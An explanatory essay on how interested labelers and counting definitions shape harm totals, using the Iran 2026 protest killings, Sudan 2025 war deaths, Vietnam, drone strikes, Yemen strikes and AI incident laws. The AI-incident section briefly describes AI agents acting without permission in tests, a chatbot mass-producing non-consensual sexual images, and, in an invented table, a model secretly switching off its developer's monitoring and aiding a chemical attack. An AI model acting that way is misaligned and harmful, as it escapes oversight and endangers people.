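# Counting harm when the labelers have a stake in the number

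## Harm counts and the people behind them

A harm count is a total of bad events of one kind, such as deaths in a war, crashes of driverless cars, or dangerous answers from a chatbot. People make one by judging cases one at a time, recording each judgment as a label ("civilian killed", "crash", "harmful answer"), and adding up the labels. The labelers' stake is whatever they, or those who direct or pay them, gain or lose depending on the size of the total. Researchers who count war deaths have dealt with interested labelers the longest and developed most of the methods for doing so. AI developers have since run into the same problem because they also use labels to train and grade their systems.

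### The killings in Iran in January 2026

Most of the difficulties appear in the rival counts of protesters killed in Iran in January 2026. Protests over the economy had begun on 28 December and spread to all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January the government shut down the internet and the telephone networks, and most of the killing happened that night and the next day.

The Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, a state body whose head the Supreme Leader appoints, announced the government's death toll of 3,117 on 21 January and classed 690 of the dead as "rioters", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). The foundation counted the other 2,427 as martyrs, a group that included both bystanders and security forces, as DW reported in *Protests in Iran* (2026). On 1 February the president's office published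 2,986 names, drawn from state forensic service records, and said that 131 bodies remained unidentified, according to Siasat's *Iran publishes names of nearly 3,000 dead during protests*. Motamedi, writing for Al Jazeera, noted that the list omits where, when and how each person died and who killed them, and does not separate protesters from state forces.

A low total made the crackdown look smaller, and the announcement came two days before an emergency session of the UN Human Rights Council. In Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026), Mahmood Amiry-Moghaddam, the Norway-based group's director, called the timing a deliberate attempt to influence the meeting. The government also had a stake in who got the blame. Officials attributed the violence to terrorists backed by Israel and the United States, and the courts have punished protesters accordingly. *Iran Executes Protest Detainees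 as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026) reported at least 121 death sentences and the execution of three men whom the judiciary accused of carrying out operations for Israel.

The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) is based in the United States and works through a network of contacts inside Iran. By early February it had verified 6,872 deaths and was investigating another 11,280 cases, Walden (2026) reported in *'Unprecedented mass killing'*. Its staff checked cases against primary sources and compared videos with independent reports of gunfire at the same place. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter*, a 1,350-page report from later that month, raised the total to 7,007: 6,488 protesters, 236 children, 76 other civilians and 207 members of military and government forces. HRANA has an indirect stake in the count because its parent organisation takes money from the National Endowment for Democracy,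 which the US Congress created and funds. Drop Site News complained in *For Iran Casualty Counts, Western Media Leaned Heavily on U.S.-Funded Iranian Rights* that no Western outlet disclosed this funding.

Iran Human Rights had counted 3,428 protesters killed when it stopped regular updates in mid-January because it could no longer confirm cases by its own standard, normally two independent sources. Much of that number seems to rest on a single total. The group's *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* cites Health Ministry sources who put the dead of 8 to 12 January at around 3,500, state forces included. The group also suggested a figure of about 25,000. Over five years the authorities had announced, on average, only 12 percent of the executions that the group recorded, and dividing the official toll of 3,117 by 0.12 gives about 26,000. Nothing shows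 that a state hides protest deaths at the same rate as executions, so this figure is a guess. In September the group published a list of more than 4,200 named dead and put another 324 cases in an appendix because each had only one unofficial source, according to Radio Farda's *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه را* (2026). Amiry-Moghaddam wants those who ordered the killings held to account, and a larger toll strengthens that case.

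The claims of 30,000 or more came from other sources. Time's *Iran Killed 30,000 Protesters in Two Days, According to Local Health Officials* (2026) relied on two unnamed senior Health Ministry officials. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain, first reported 12,000 dead and then, on 25 January, more than 36,500. Its article *Over 36,500 killed in Iran's deadliest massacre, documents reveal* (2026) bases the higher figure on unnamed sources' accounts of reports by the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence arm. The editors said they had reviewed classified documents but did not publish them.

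*Updated Working Paper* (Parasta, 2026) explains how Amir-Mobarez Parasta, an eye surgeon in Munich, reached his estimate. He added up 25,654 hospital deaths in sixteen cities, which eight coordinators had gathered from unnamed hospital contacts. For the rest of the country he added 2,506 deaths, or 30 percent of Tehran's 8,354. He assumed that the resulting 28,160 made up 85 percent of the true total, and dividing by 0.85 gave him roughly 33,130. Parasta called this a conservative lower bound, and his adjustments are modest, adding only 29 percent to the hospital count. But the estimate depends almost entirely on the hospital figures, which no outsider can check.

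In *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?*, Jamshidi describes both Parasta and Iran International as supporters of regime change and of Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. Jamshidi is a law professor who opposed the war that followed, so this is a critic's account, but politicians' use of the number is documented. President Trump cited 32,000 dead a few days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and later said 42,000.

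The official figure is too low. Iran Human Rights found that the president's list omits at least 47 people whom local governors' offices or state media had named as dead, and the group's own list has over a thousand more names. It is much harder to say how far the true number is above 4,200. HRANA's count of 7,007 is plausible, although HRANA has published only 4,555 of the names, according to *A Name-Based Reckoning* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. HRANA withholds names when publishing them would endanger relatives. Nobody has ruled out a figure of 30,000 or published evidence that would confirm it. Amiry-Moghaddam called figures above 36,000 "absolutely realistic" when his own group had confirmed about a tenth as many deaths.

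### Four kinds of count

An official tally is a total that a government or other authority compiles from its own records, such as morgue registers and death certificates. The authority can count cases that no outsider sees, but it also decides what to release.

A documented count, like those of HRANA and Iran Human Rights, is a tally of individually recorded cases. It leaves out unrecorded cases, so its makers usually present it as a minimum.

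In a household survey, researchers ask a random sample of households about deaths, then scale the answers up to the whole population. They can pick up deaths that no institution registered if they can reach people's homes and people dare to answer.

To estimate a death toll from linked lists, statisticians match several separate lists of victims and use the overlap to work out how many deaths none of the lists recorded. This requires lists detailed enough to match, and Parasta wrote in January that none were available.

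The five-figure claims about Iran belong to none of these kinds. Iran International relayed totals that someone else had produced by an unknown method, and Parasta multiplied reported totals by assumed factors. More lists of names are available than in January, because the government, HRANA and Iran Human Rights have all now published them. The government's list also gives the father's name and part of the national identity number.

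### Why counts of the same event differ

Some of the disagreement comes only from differing definitions. A harm definition is the written rule for which events, victims, causes and levels of evidence enter the count. HRANA's total covers fifty days and includes dead members of the state's forces, while Iran International's covers two days. HRANA leaves out eight civilians who died in clashes with other civilians. According to Iran Human Rights, Iran has since executed at least 29 people in connection with the protests, and whether they belong in the toll also depends on the definition.

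Two counters with the same definition will still differ if they reach different cases. The blackout cut documenters off from witnesses, families feared reprisals, and the 3,428 deaths that Iran Human Rights had confirmed by mid-January came from only 15 provinces. NIAC subtracted the government's 3,117 from HRANA's 4,555 published names and described the difference as 1,438 additional people, but that is correct only if everyone on the official list is also on HRANA's. The government had by then published 3,038 names, so the two lists together could hold anything from 4,555 to 7,593 different people. Iran International said in February that it had information on 6,634 deaths and that fewer than 100 of those people appeared on the official list. So small an overlap between two records of the same killings could reflect concealment, names that failed to match or bad data, and a reader cannot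 tell which without the underlying records.

Other differences depend on how labelers judge a single case. Amir-Hesam Khodayari-Fard, aged 22, died of gunshot wounds in Kuhdasht on 31 December. The Revolutionary Guards described him as a member of the Basij, their volunteer militia, but his father denied this at the funeral and said that security forces had killed him, according to KHRN's *At least 150 Kurdish citizens killed in Iran protest crackdown* (2026). Social media accounts reported that another man, Ali Rahbar, had been executed in custody. The judiciary's news agency replied that no such person had been held in the province's prisons. The name then appeared in row 1285 of the official list of people killed during the protests, according to Iran Human Rights' *IHRNGO Warns of Protester Death Sentences, Executions and Extrajudicial Killings*. A labeler has very little evidence for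 choosing between "killed at a protest" and "killed in detention".

Deliberate distortion is a separate problem, because the person doing it knows the label is false. A witness told the UN Human Rights Council's investigators that the authorities threatened to bury victims in unknown places unless their families declared them martyrs killed by terrorists. A source told DW that after relatives refused to sign a statement that their dead son belonged to the Basij, officials demanded money for his body. Such a signature changes the category a death is counted in but not the total, so checking the total would miss it. The other side's documenters also received false material, and both HRANA and Iran Human Rights had to weed out altered videos. A coerced label and an honest mistake look the same in the records, and telling them apart usually requires comparing many cases.

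People with a stake in a count can push it up or down, sometimes both at once. The Iranian government wanted a low death toll, but with many of the dead labeled martyrs. Families of martyrs receive state support, so they have a reason to accept the label even if they know it is false. The government's exiled opponents benefit from a high death toll.

None of this shows that any particular figure is wrong. Whatever one thinks of HRANA's funding, it has been accurate in several earlier rounds of unrest, as Michigan Public (2026) noted. A claim that hurts its source also deserves more weight than one that helps it. When a government that wants a low number concedes about 3,000 deaths, there is little reason to doubt that at least roughly that many people died. Opposing sides also sometimes give similar figures. Iran International reported that some Iranian officials put the number of dead security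 personnel at 200, and HRANA's figure for military and government forces is 207.

### What labeling errors do to a rate

Three quantities describe how a set of labels relates to the truth. Prevalence is the share of cases that really are harms. Sensitivity is the share of true harms that labelers label as harms, and specificity is the share of non-harms that they label as non-harms. The share of all cases that ends up with the label "harm" is then

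observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the harms that labelers caught, and the second is the non-harms that they wrongly added.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office holds 10,000 death records from the weeks of a crackdown, and that security forces killed 500 of these people, a prevalence of 5 percent. Labelers who lean towards a high count might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.95. They correctly label 475 of the killings but also count 475 of the 9,500 other deaths as killings, so they report a rate of 9.5 percent, nearly double the true rate. Labelers who lean the other way, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, count 300 of the killings and 95 of the other deaths, so they report 395 killings, or 3.95 percent. When harms are rare, a change in specificity affects the count much more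 than an equal change in sensitivity. Here one percentage point of specificity changes the count by 95 records, and one point of sensitivity changes it by 5.

Errors can also cancel. With a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.98, the office reports the correct total of 500 killings from 310 correct labels and 190 wrong ones.

Anyone who knew both error rates could run the formula backwards, as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1:

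prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the office that reported 9.5 percent, this gives 0.045 / 0.90, which is the true 5 percent. But somebody has to estimate the error rates from cases whose answers are already known, and with interested labelers those rates may change when the stake does. A change of definition alters the prevalence, while misjudgment and distortion alter the error rates. The formula covers only labeled cases, so it leaves out deaths that nobody recorded.

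### How the labels reach AI systems

Developers train models on labeled examples. A model learns to predict the label that the labelers would have given, so it tends to reproduce their mistakes, both missed harms and false ones, along with their correct labels.

Developers also judge a model's performance against labels. Labels used this way are called the ground truth, meaning that a count, a model or a test treats them as correct, whether or not they are. Suppose a developer tests models on the labels from the office whose total of 500 was right by accident. A model that copied the office's mistakes exactly would get a perfect score. A model that classified all 10,000 records correctly would flag the 500 real killings, but the office labeled only 310 of them as killings. By the test's measure, that model would find only 62 percent of the killings, and 190 of its correct answers would count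 as false alarms.

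## Deciding what counts as a harm

Measuring a labeler's sensitivity or specificity requires a definition of which cases are harms. The choice of definition can affect the total more than any labeler's mistakes. Two careful teams tracking the war in Sudan published death tolls for 2025 that differ almost fourfold, mostly because their counting rules differ. Someone with a stake in the total can also move it by changing the definition, without mislabeling any case.

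### The choices behind a definition

A count can add up events or victims. HRANA and Iran Human Rights count people, so each death is one record. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and ACLED, a monitoring organisation, track war deaths worldwide by recording events, each with a death toll. With AI the unit is less obvious. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during its tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A database could enter that as nineteen incidents, ten or one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of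 people who had not consented. In that case the choice of unit could change a total by millions.

The victim's status matters in most war counts. UCDP sorts deaths into state-based conflict, fighting between non-state groups, and one-sided violence, in which a government or an armed group deliberately targets civilians. It counts civilians killed in crossfire as battle deaths, so its figure for one-sided violence does not include all civilian deaths. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) write in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* that the split between civilians and combatants is uncertain, especially in gang violence and when armies shell or bomb cities.

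The count also depends on which causes of death it includes. *War-time mortality in Sudan*, a study from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated that 61,202 people died of all causes in Khartoum State in the war's first 14 months, 26,024 of them from intentional injuries. A count of direct deaths would use the second number. Counting everyone the war killed would require an estimate of peacetime mortality, so that deaths that would have happened anyway could be subtracted from the total.

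Counting deaths by calendar year can exclude whole conflicts. UCDP recognises an armed conflict only if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and UCDP's *Government of Sudan* applies the same threshold to civilians killed in one-sided violence. A new conflict that kills 20 people in December and 20 in January therefore does not qualify in either year.

A definition of harm also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. In *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) explain that UCDP records a low, best and high figure for every event. When trusted sources disagree about a one-day event, the coders take the low figure from a source that probably understates deaths, such as a government official. The best figure is the lower estimate from a credible source, and the high figure can come from claims by the government or the rebels.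 If only a biased source reports the deaths, coders often enter zero as both the low and best figures and record the claim as the high one. This is sensible because a party to the war can push up the high figure much more easily than the best one, but it only works if users know what the figures mean. The coders also convert vague words into numbers, recording "many" dead as 3 and "dozens" as 24.

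War datasets count deaths that have happened, so the question of whether a near miss counts rarely comes up. Definitions of an AI incident differ on it. The last choice is how to treat a death toll that nobody can split into incidents, and it explains much of the disagreement over Sudan.

### Sudan in 2025

The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have fought Sudan's army since April 2023. In October 2025, after an 18-month siege, they captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, and massacred civilians there. ACLED recorded about 19,000 deaths across Sudan in 2025. UCDP recorded more than 70,000, at least 60,000 of them in attacks on civilians and over 10,000 in fighting (Paola Vesco and four colleagues, *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000*, allAfrica, 2026).

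Nearly all of the gap between UCDP's and ACLED's counts comes from El Fasher. UCDP's best estimate for the city is 60,000 deaths, which leaves somewhat more than 10,000 for the rest of Sudan, and ACLED may well have recorded more than that outside the city. So it would be wrong to say that UCDP simply counts more generously.

The two organisations differ in how they treat death tolls that aren't broken down by incident. If a source gives only a total for an area or a period, UCDP subtracts the deaths it has already recorded incident by incident and enters the rest as a "summary event". For example, if a report says that 500 people died in a district in March, and UCDP has already recorded twelve incidents there that month with 140 deaths, the summary event gets 360. Summary events make up less than 8 percent of UCDP's records, but a single one can contain tens of thousands of deaths. ACLED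 requires each death to be linked to a discrete event. In exceptional cases it spreads a credible total across events already in its data, which it calls "fatality splitting", as it did with a Human Rights Watch report on West Darfur. It cannot have done this with anything close to the full 60,000 for El Fasher, because its national total is only 19,000.

An incident-by-incident record works poorly for a massacre under a communications blackout. ACLED (2025) recorded nearly 400 incidents of violence against civilians in and around El Fasher from the start of the war until 24 October 2025, just before the city fell, with over 1,400 deaths, or between three and four per incident. A month after the massacre began, ACLED still put the national total for the year at just over 17,000.

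The rule for conflicting sources matters at least as much. The UN human rights office counted more than 6,000 people killed in three days, according to Associated Press' *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026). The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale estimated at least 60,000 over a longer period that ran to the end of December, according to Vesco's article. ACLED takes the most conservative figure when sources disagree, while UCDP used Yale's. Even if ACLED had accepted summary events, it would have used the UN's number under this rule, and its national total would have stayed at around 25,000 or less. A coder could object that the two figures don't conflict, since one covers three days and the other about two months.

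ACLED publishes one number per event, while UCDP publishes a low, a best and a high figure. For El Fasher, UCDP's high figure is 75,000 and its low figure is much lower than 60,000. UCDP gives this range to signal that the true number is uncertain, but journalists usually quote only the best figure, so most readers never see the range.

ACLED instead says its figures are lower than others mainly because the higher tolls include people who died of hunger or lack of medical care. That is true of some estimates, such as the 150,000 that a US envoy cited in 2024. But it can't explain the gap with UCDP, which counts only direct deaths. It doesn't explain the Khartoum study either, because the 26,024 deaths from intentional injury in that one state exceed what ACLED recorded for the whole country over the same months.

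Nathaniel Raymond, who directs the Yale lab, described the evidence for the figure of 60,000 to a UK parliamentary committee in *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026). The lab used reports from people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and satellite images of more than 150 piles consistent with clusters of bodies. The images are strong evidence of mass killing, but they don't show how many bodies a pile holds, so the number must depend heavily on the human sources. Raymond calls the estimate conservative, yet he writes that as many as 60,000 "may have been murdered". The lab also has a kind of stake in the number, because it had warned of a massacre for two years and a high toll would confirm its warnings. But it gave up US State Department money in January 2024 so that it could issue those warnings independently.

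According to Vesco's article, Sudanese media, aid groups and UN agencies corroborate UCDP's figure. The UN corroborates the fact of the massacre more than its size. Repetition can also look like corroboration. WNCW (2026), a US radio station, carried a report that attributed the 60,000 deaths to the UN and placed them within a few days, but the UN's own figure for civilian deaths in all of Sudan in 2025 was 11,300, according to the UK Home Office's *SDN CPIN Security situation*. The best reading is that ACLED's 19,000 is a minimum, as ACLED says, and that UCDP's 70,000 is only as reliable as one uncertain estimate for one city.

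### Turning one number into a range

UCDP's low and high figures come from coding rules and are not the ends of a confidence interval. For about three quarters of events, the low, best and high figures are identical because only one trusted estimate exists. Vesco and colleagues therefore tried to measure the uncertainty by asking the people who know the coding best.

Fifteen UCDP coders took part in a workshop, and 13 of the team then completed a survey in May and June 2023. For each of 19 reported death tolls, from 0 to 100,000, they estimated how likely it was that the true number lay in various ranges. For an event with 13 reported deaths, one coder put a 64 percent chance on exactly 13, about 19 percent on 14 to 24, and 12 percent on 4 to 12.

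The researchers then looked for a formula that would reproduce such answers for any reported number. The best fit mixes two parts. With probability w, the reported number r is exactly right. Otherwise the true number follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, which has its peak at m and a spread of s. Leaving out small corrections for numbers that stand for vague words, the fitted equations are (with natural logarithms):

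log(m + 1) = 0.592 + 0.933 × log(r + 1)

log(s) = −0.307 + 0.831 × log(r + 1)

log(w / (1 − w)) = −0.095 − 0.051 × log(r + 1)

For an event with 100 reported deaths, w is 0.42, m is about 133 and s is about 34. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is m + 0.577s, which is about 153 here. The overall mean is therefore 0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 153, or about 131, so the coders in effect expect such an event to have killed about 30 percent more people than UCDP reported. For an event with one reported death, the expected undercount is around 100 percent of the reported figure. The undercount shrinks as events get larger and disappears at about 23,000 reported deaths. Above that, the model's mean is slightly below the reported figure.

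To get a range for a whole war, the researchers draw a random value for each event, add up the values, and repeat this 1,000 times. For Syria in 2020–2022, where UCDP recorded many small events, the estimate was almost 60 percent above the recorded total. For Ethiopia, the estimate was close to the recorded total but much less certain, because a single event accounted for 75,340 deaths. The model gave about a 10 percent chance that the Ethiopian total was at least 10,000 too low, and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high.

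Sudan in 2025 resembles Ethiopia. If El Fasher is treated as a single event of 60,000 deaths, the 2024 equations give a mean of about 57,000. According to the headline of Vesco's 2026 article, the national toll could be as high as 100,000, which is far out in the upper tail under those equations.

Nothing in the model independently checks whether the coders are right. It converts 13 people's beliefs about their own dataset into probabilities. It also cannot cover events that no source reported. Vesco and colleagues warn against applying it to other datasets, so nobody should use it to correct ACLED's figures. Still, publishing a distribution makes it harder to mistake a number like 60,000 for a measurement.

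### When a party to the war draws the line

UCDP and ACLED gain little from a higher or lower toll. Armies do have a stake, and they often write the definitions.

In 1967 the CIA and the US military command in Vietnam disagreed about the size of the enemy. The command was giving the press a total of about 299,000, which included part-time village militias at an old, low estimate. Captured documents studied by the CIA analyst Sam Adams suggested far larger numbers. The command proposed dropping the militias from the total. Its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, explained in an August cable that counting them would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wrote that "we have been projecting an image of success" and feared that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion. The CIA gave way in September. The November intelligence estimate put enemy military forces at 223,000 to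 248,000 and mentioned the militias only in the text. This account comes from Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), which the CIA published.

The command answered that the militias consisted largely of old people, women and boys, had few weapons and played no role in attacks. CIA analysts replied that militia members laid mines and booby traps that killed and wounded Americans. General William Westmoreland, who had led the command, sued CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused the command of conspiring to understate enemy strength. He dropped the suit in a 1985 settlement without payment, before the jury reached a verdict.

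Either definition was defensible, but changing it in the middle of a series was a problem because readers who compared the new total with the old one would see an enemy in decline. How the result would look was one reason for the change. Dead militia members could still be counted as enemy killed.

The second case concerns US drone strikes. Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (2012) that the government in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence after their deaths proved them innocent. Becker and Shane attributed this to several unnamed administration officials. Counterterrorism officials defended the approach, saying that people found near a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably involved.

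A rule like this sets a default label. Suppose a strike kills ten men, four of them civilians. If the dead are counted as fighters by default and evidence later clears one, the official count is one civilian. If they are counted as civilians by default and evidence shows that three were fighters, the count is seven. The total depends more on the default when there is less investigation.

The Director of National Intelligence denied in July 2016 that the government treated all military-age males near a target as combatants. In the same release, the Director reported 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, and acknowledged that outside groups' estimates ranged from over 200 to about 900. The release gave no figures for individual strikes, so outsiders could not check the denial or the count.

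### What counts as an AI incident

Companies and governments are now writing comparable rules for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has the broadest of the four official definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be damage to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of rights, including labour and intellectual property rights. The definition excludes events that could have caused harm but didn't, which the OECD classifies separately as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that recorded 362 incidents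 in 2025, does include near harms.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but higher thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. That leaves out minor injuries, near misses and a blackout that engineers fix the same day. A breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights also counts, although Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody has translated those obligations into signs that a developer could look for in its data.

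California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its "critical safety incidents" are of four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
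- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Every kind except the fourth requires actual harm. Most everyday harms, such as a wrongful arrest or a single fatal medical error, fit none of these kinds. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

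None of these laws lets a regulator add up small harms that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues ran ten real incidents through their own test procedure to see which would reach the authorities. The Grok images passed only after the researchers grouped them, because no single image was severe enough. For harms that never stop, the researchers suggest that regulators watch for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses.

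The company usually decides first whether an event counts as a harm. Under the AI Act, a provider has to judge whether its system caused the harm or was reasonably likely to have done so. In California, a developer has to judge whether a deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, often from records that only the developer holds. Both companies have an obvious reason to answer no. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news reports, so companies don't choose which ones it includes, but it misses harms that journalists didn't cover.

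As of December 2026, only some of these reporting duties are in force, and the OECD's definition creates none. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when someone is in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act's separate duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, has deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. It was due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators moved to postpone the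 high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

### Ten events under three definitions

The ten events in this table are invented. The columns show only whether each event meets the definition, not whether anyone has to report it. The results are the same for New York and California.

| Event | OECD | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hospital's triage system sends a heart-attack patient home, and the patient dies | Yes | Yes | No |
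| 2. A chatbot's bad advice makes a user sick for a day | Yes | No | No |
| 3. A hiring system illegally rejects 400 applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. A faulty control system burns down an empty warehouse | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5. Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody has come to harm so far | No | No | No |
| 6. A frontier model in ordinary use secretly switches off its developer's monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
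| 7. A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | No | No |
| 8. An AI error cuts off a city's water for three hours | Yes | No | No |
| 9. A frontier model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10. The model gives the same help to three unconnected groups, whose attacks kill 20 people each | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **2** |

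Event 9 is the only event that all three definitions count as a harm. Events 9 and 10 each kill 60 people, but California's threshold applies to a single incident, so the deaths in event 10 don't count. The unit of counting matters even more than the definition here. If the OECD's monitor entered each rejected applicant separately, its total would rise from 7 to 406.

Event 6 counts in California only because the increase in risk is marked as material in the table. In practice, the developer would make that judgment about its own model, and if it decided the increase was not material, California's total would fall from two to one.

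## Choosing labelers and finding out what each stands to gain

The people who know most about a harm often have a stake in the total. After an airstrike, the air force has the video, the local authorities have the bodies, and relatives know who the dead were. A count that excluded all of them would have almost no evidence. It is more practical to find out what each party stands to gain, and to keep those with the most to gain away from decisions that nobody else can check.

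### Mapping the stakes

A stake map starts with a list of everyone who can affect a label. The list includes whoever writes the definition, gathers the evidence, makes the final judgment, pays for the work or publishes the total, as well as the victims and the people who might get the blame. Three questions then apply to each party:

1. What does it gain from a high count, and what from a low one? The gain can be money, legal safety, reputation or political support, and a party may care more about one category than about the total.
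2. Does it control the evidence, the definition or the final judgment?
3. Who can check its work, and can the checker see the same evidence?

A party with a weak motive can do more damage than one with a strong motive if the first controls everything unchecked and the second has no control and can do little except complain. Whoever maps the parties' motives and control should do so before the totals are known and note the evidence for each supposed motive, because people can easily think of a motive for anyone whose number they dislike.

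### US airstrikes in Yemen

From 15 March to 6 May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, sent to Congress in August 2026, the Department of War accepts that three of the attacks killed 153 civilians: five in the capital, Sanaa, 80 at the port of Ras Isa and 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada. Airwars, a London-based nonprofit that records civilian deaths from local news, social media and other public sources, counted at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

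Almost all of this 71-death gap comes from disagreement over which incidents to accept. Airwars' minimum figures for the same three attacks are 3, 84 and 68, or 155 in total, two more than the Pentagon's. If the 224 is a sum of such minimums, the other 69 deaths occurred in at least 27 incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted, with between two and three deaths each on average.

The Pentagon hasn't necessarily rejected those incidents. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was still assessing 15 more reports from Yemen on 1 February 2026, nine months after the bombing ended. Its civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to two unnamed officials in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) and the Office of Senator Luján's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Civilian Harm War in Iran* (2026). An open case adds nothing to the published total, just like a rejected one,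 so cutting staff can lower a count without anyone mislabeling a death. Chris Woods, then the head of Airwars, described an earlier backlog to Euronews (2018), saying that the US-led coalition fighting Islamic State (ISIS) had yet to assess half of the allegations against it.

The close agreement on the three accepted incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides may have relied on the same source. Houthi-run television reported 68 dead and 47 wounded at Saada, according to Reuters' *Yemen's Houthi TV say 68 bodies recovered after US strike on Saada* (2025), and the Pentagon's table has the same numbers. They add up to 115, the number of migrants Yemen's interior ministry said the centre held, so "wounded" may mean everyone who survived. For Ras Isa port, the Houthis claimed 80 dead and 170 injured, according to VOV World's *68 killed in US air raids on detention center in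 Yemen*, and the Pentagon accepted 80 and 171. The Pentagon used intelligence, imagery and public sources for all three attacks, but the units involved visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses. Airwars has stronger evidence for Ras Isa, where it names 89 victims.

Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, did send people to some of the sites. It interviewed 59 survivors, relatives, first responders and other witnesses to US strikes since December 2023, and counted 208 civilians killed in the 2025 campaign, according to its report *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026).

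The military has an obvious reason to prefer a low count. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) uses the Pentagon's own figures to argue for war-crimes investigations into the attacks on the port and the detention centre. But some commanders also want an accurate count. Leaders at Central Command wrote in a memo that civilian harm work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal", according to Defense One (2026).

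The motives in this map are partly inferences from each party's position.

| Party | Gain from a low count | Gain from a high count | What it controls | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Central Command | Less pressure for war-crimes investigations, less embarrassment | None, though accurate counts help it to aim | Strike logs, video and the final judgment; the Pentagon sets the definition | Congress and outside groups, mostly without the logs or the intelligence |
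| Houthi authorities | Little | Sympathy, and blame for the United States | Access to the sites, local television | Field researchers who can get in, satellite images |
| Airwars | Little | Support for its view that the US undercounts | Its own definition and judgment, but little first-hand evidence | Anyone, through its public case files |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | Little | Support for its claims that the US broke the laws of war | Its interviews, definition and judgment | Others who can reach the same witnesses |
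| Survivors and relatives | Little | Recognition, possibly payment | Testimony, names of the dead | Neighbours, hospital and burial records |

Central Command has a strong stake in the official count and the final say over it, while its critics cannot see most of its evidence. Airwars is much easier to check, but a count's sources can also have a stake in it. If Airwars takes a number from Houthi television, the Houthis have an interest in that number, whatever Airwars's own motives. The relatives' financial stake is small here because the Pentagon decided that payments were not appropriate for any of the three attacks.

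It also matters who controls the definition. The Pentagon's report leaves out people who lost civilian protection by "engaging in hostilities", and it lists no civilian deaths from the US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people in 2025, according to The Intercept. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists". Applying one label to a whole group decides each case in advance, much as the reported rule on military-age men did.

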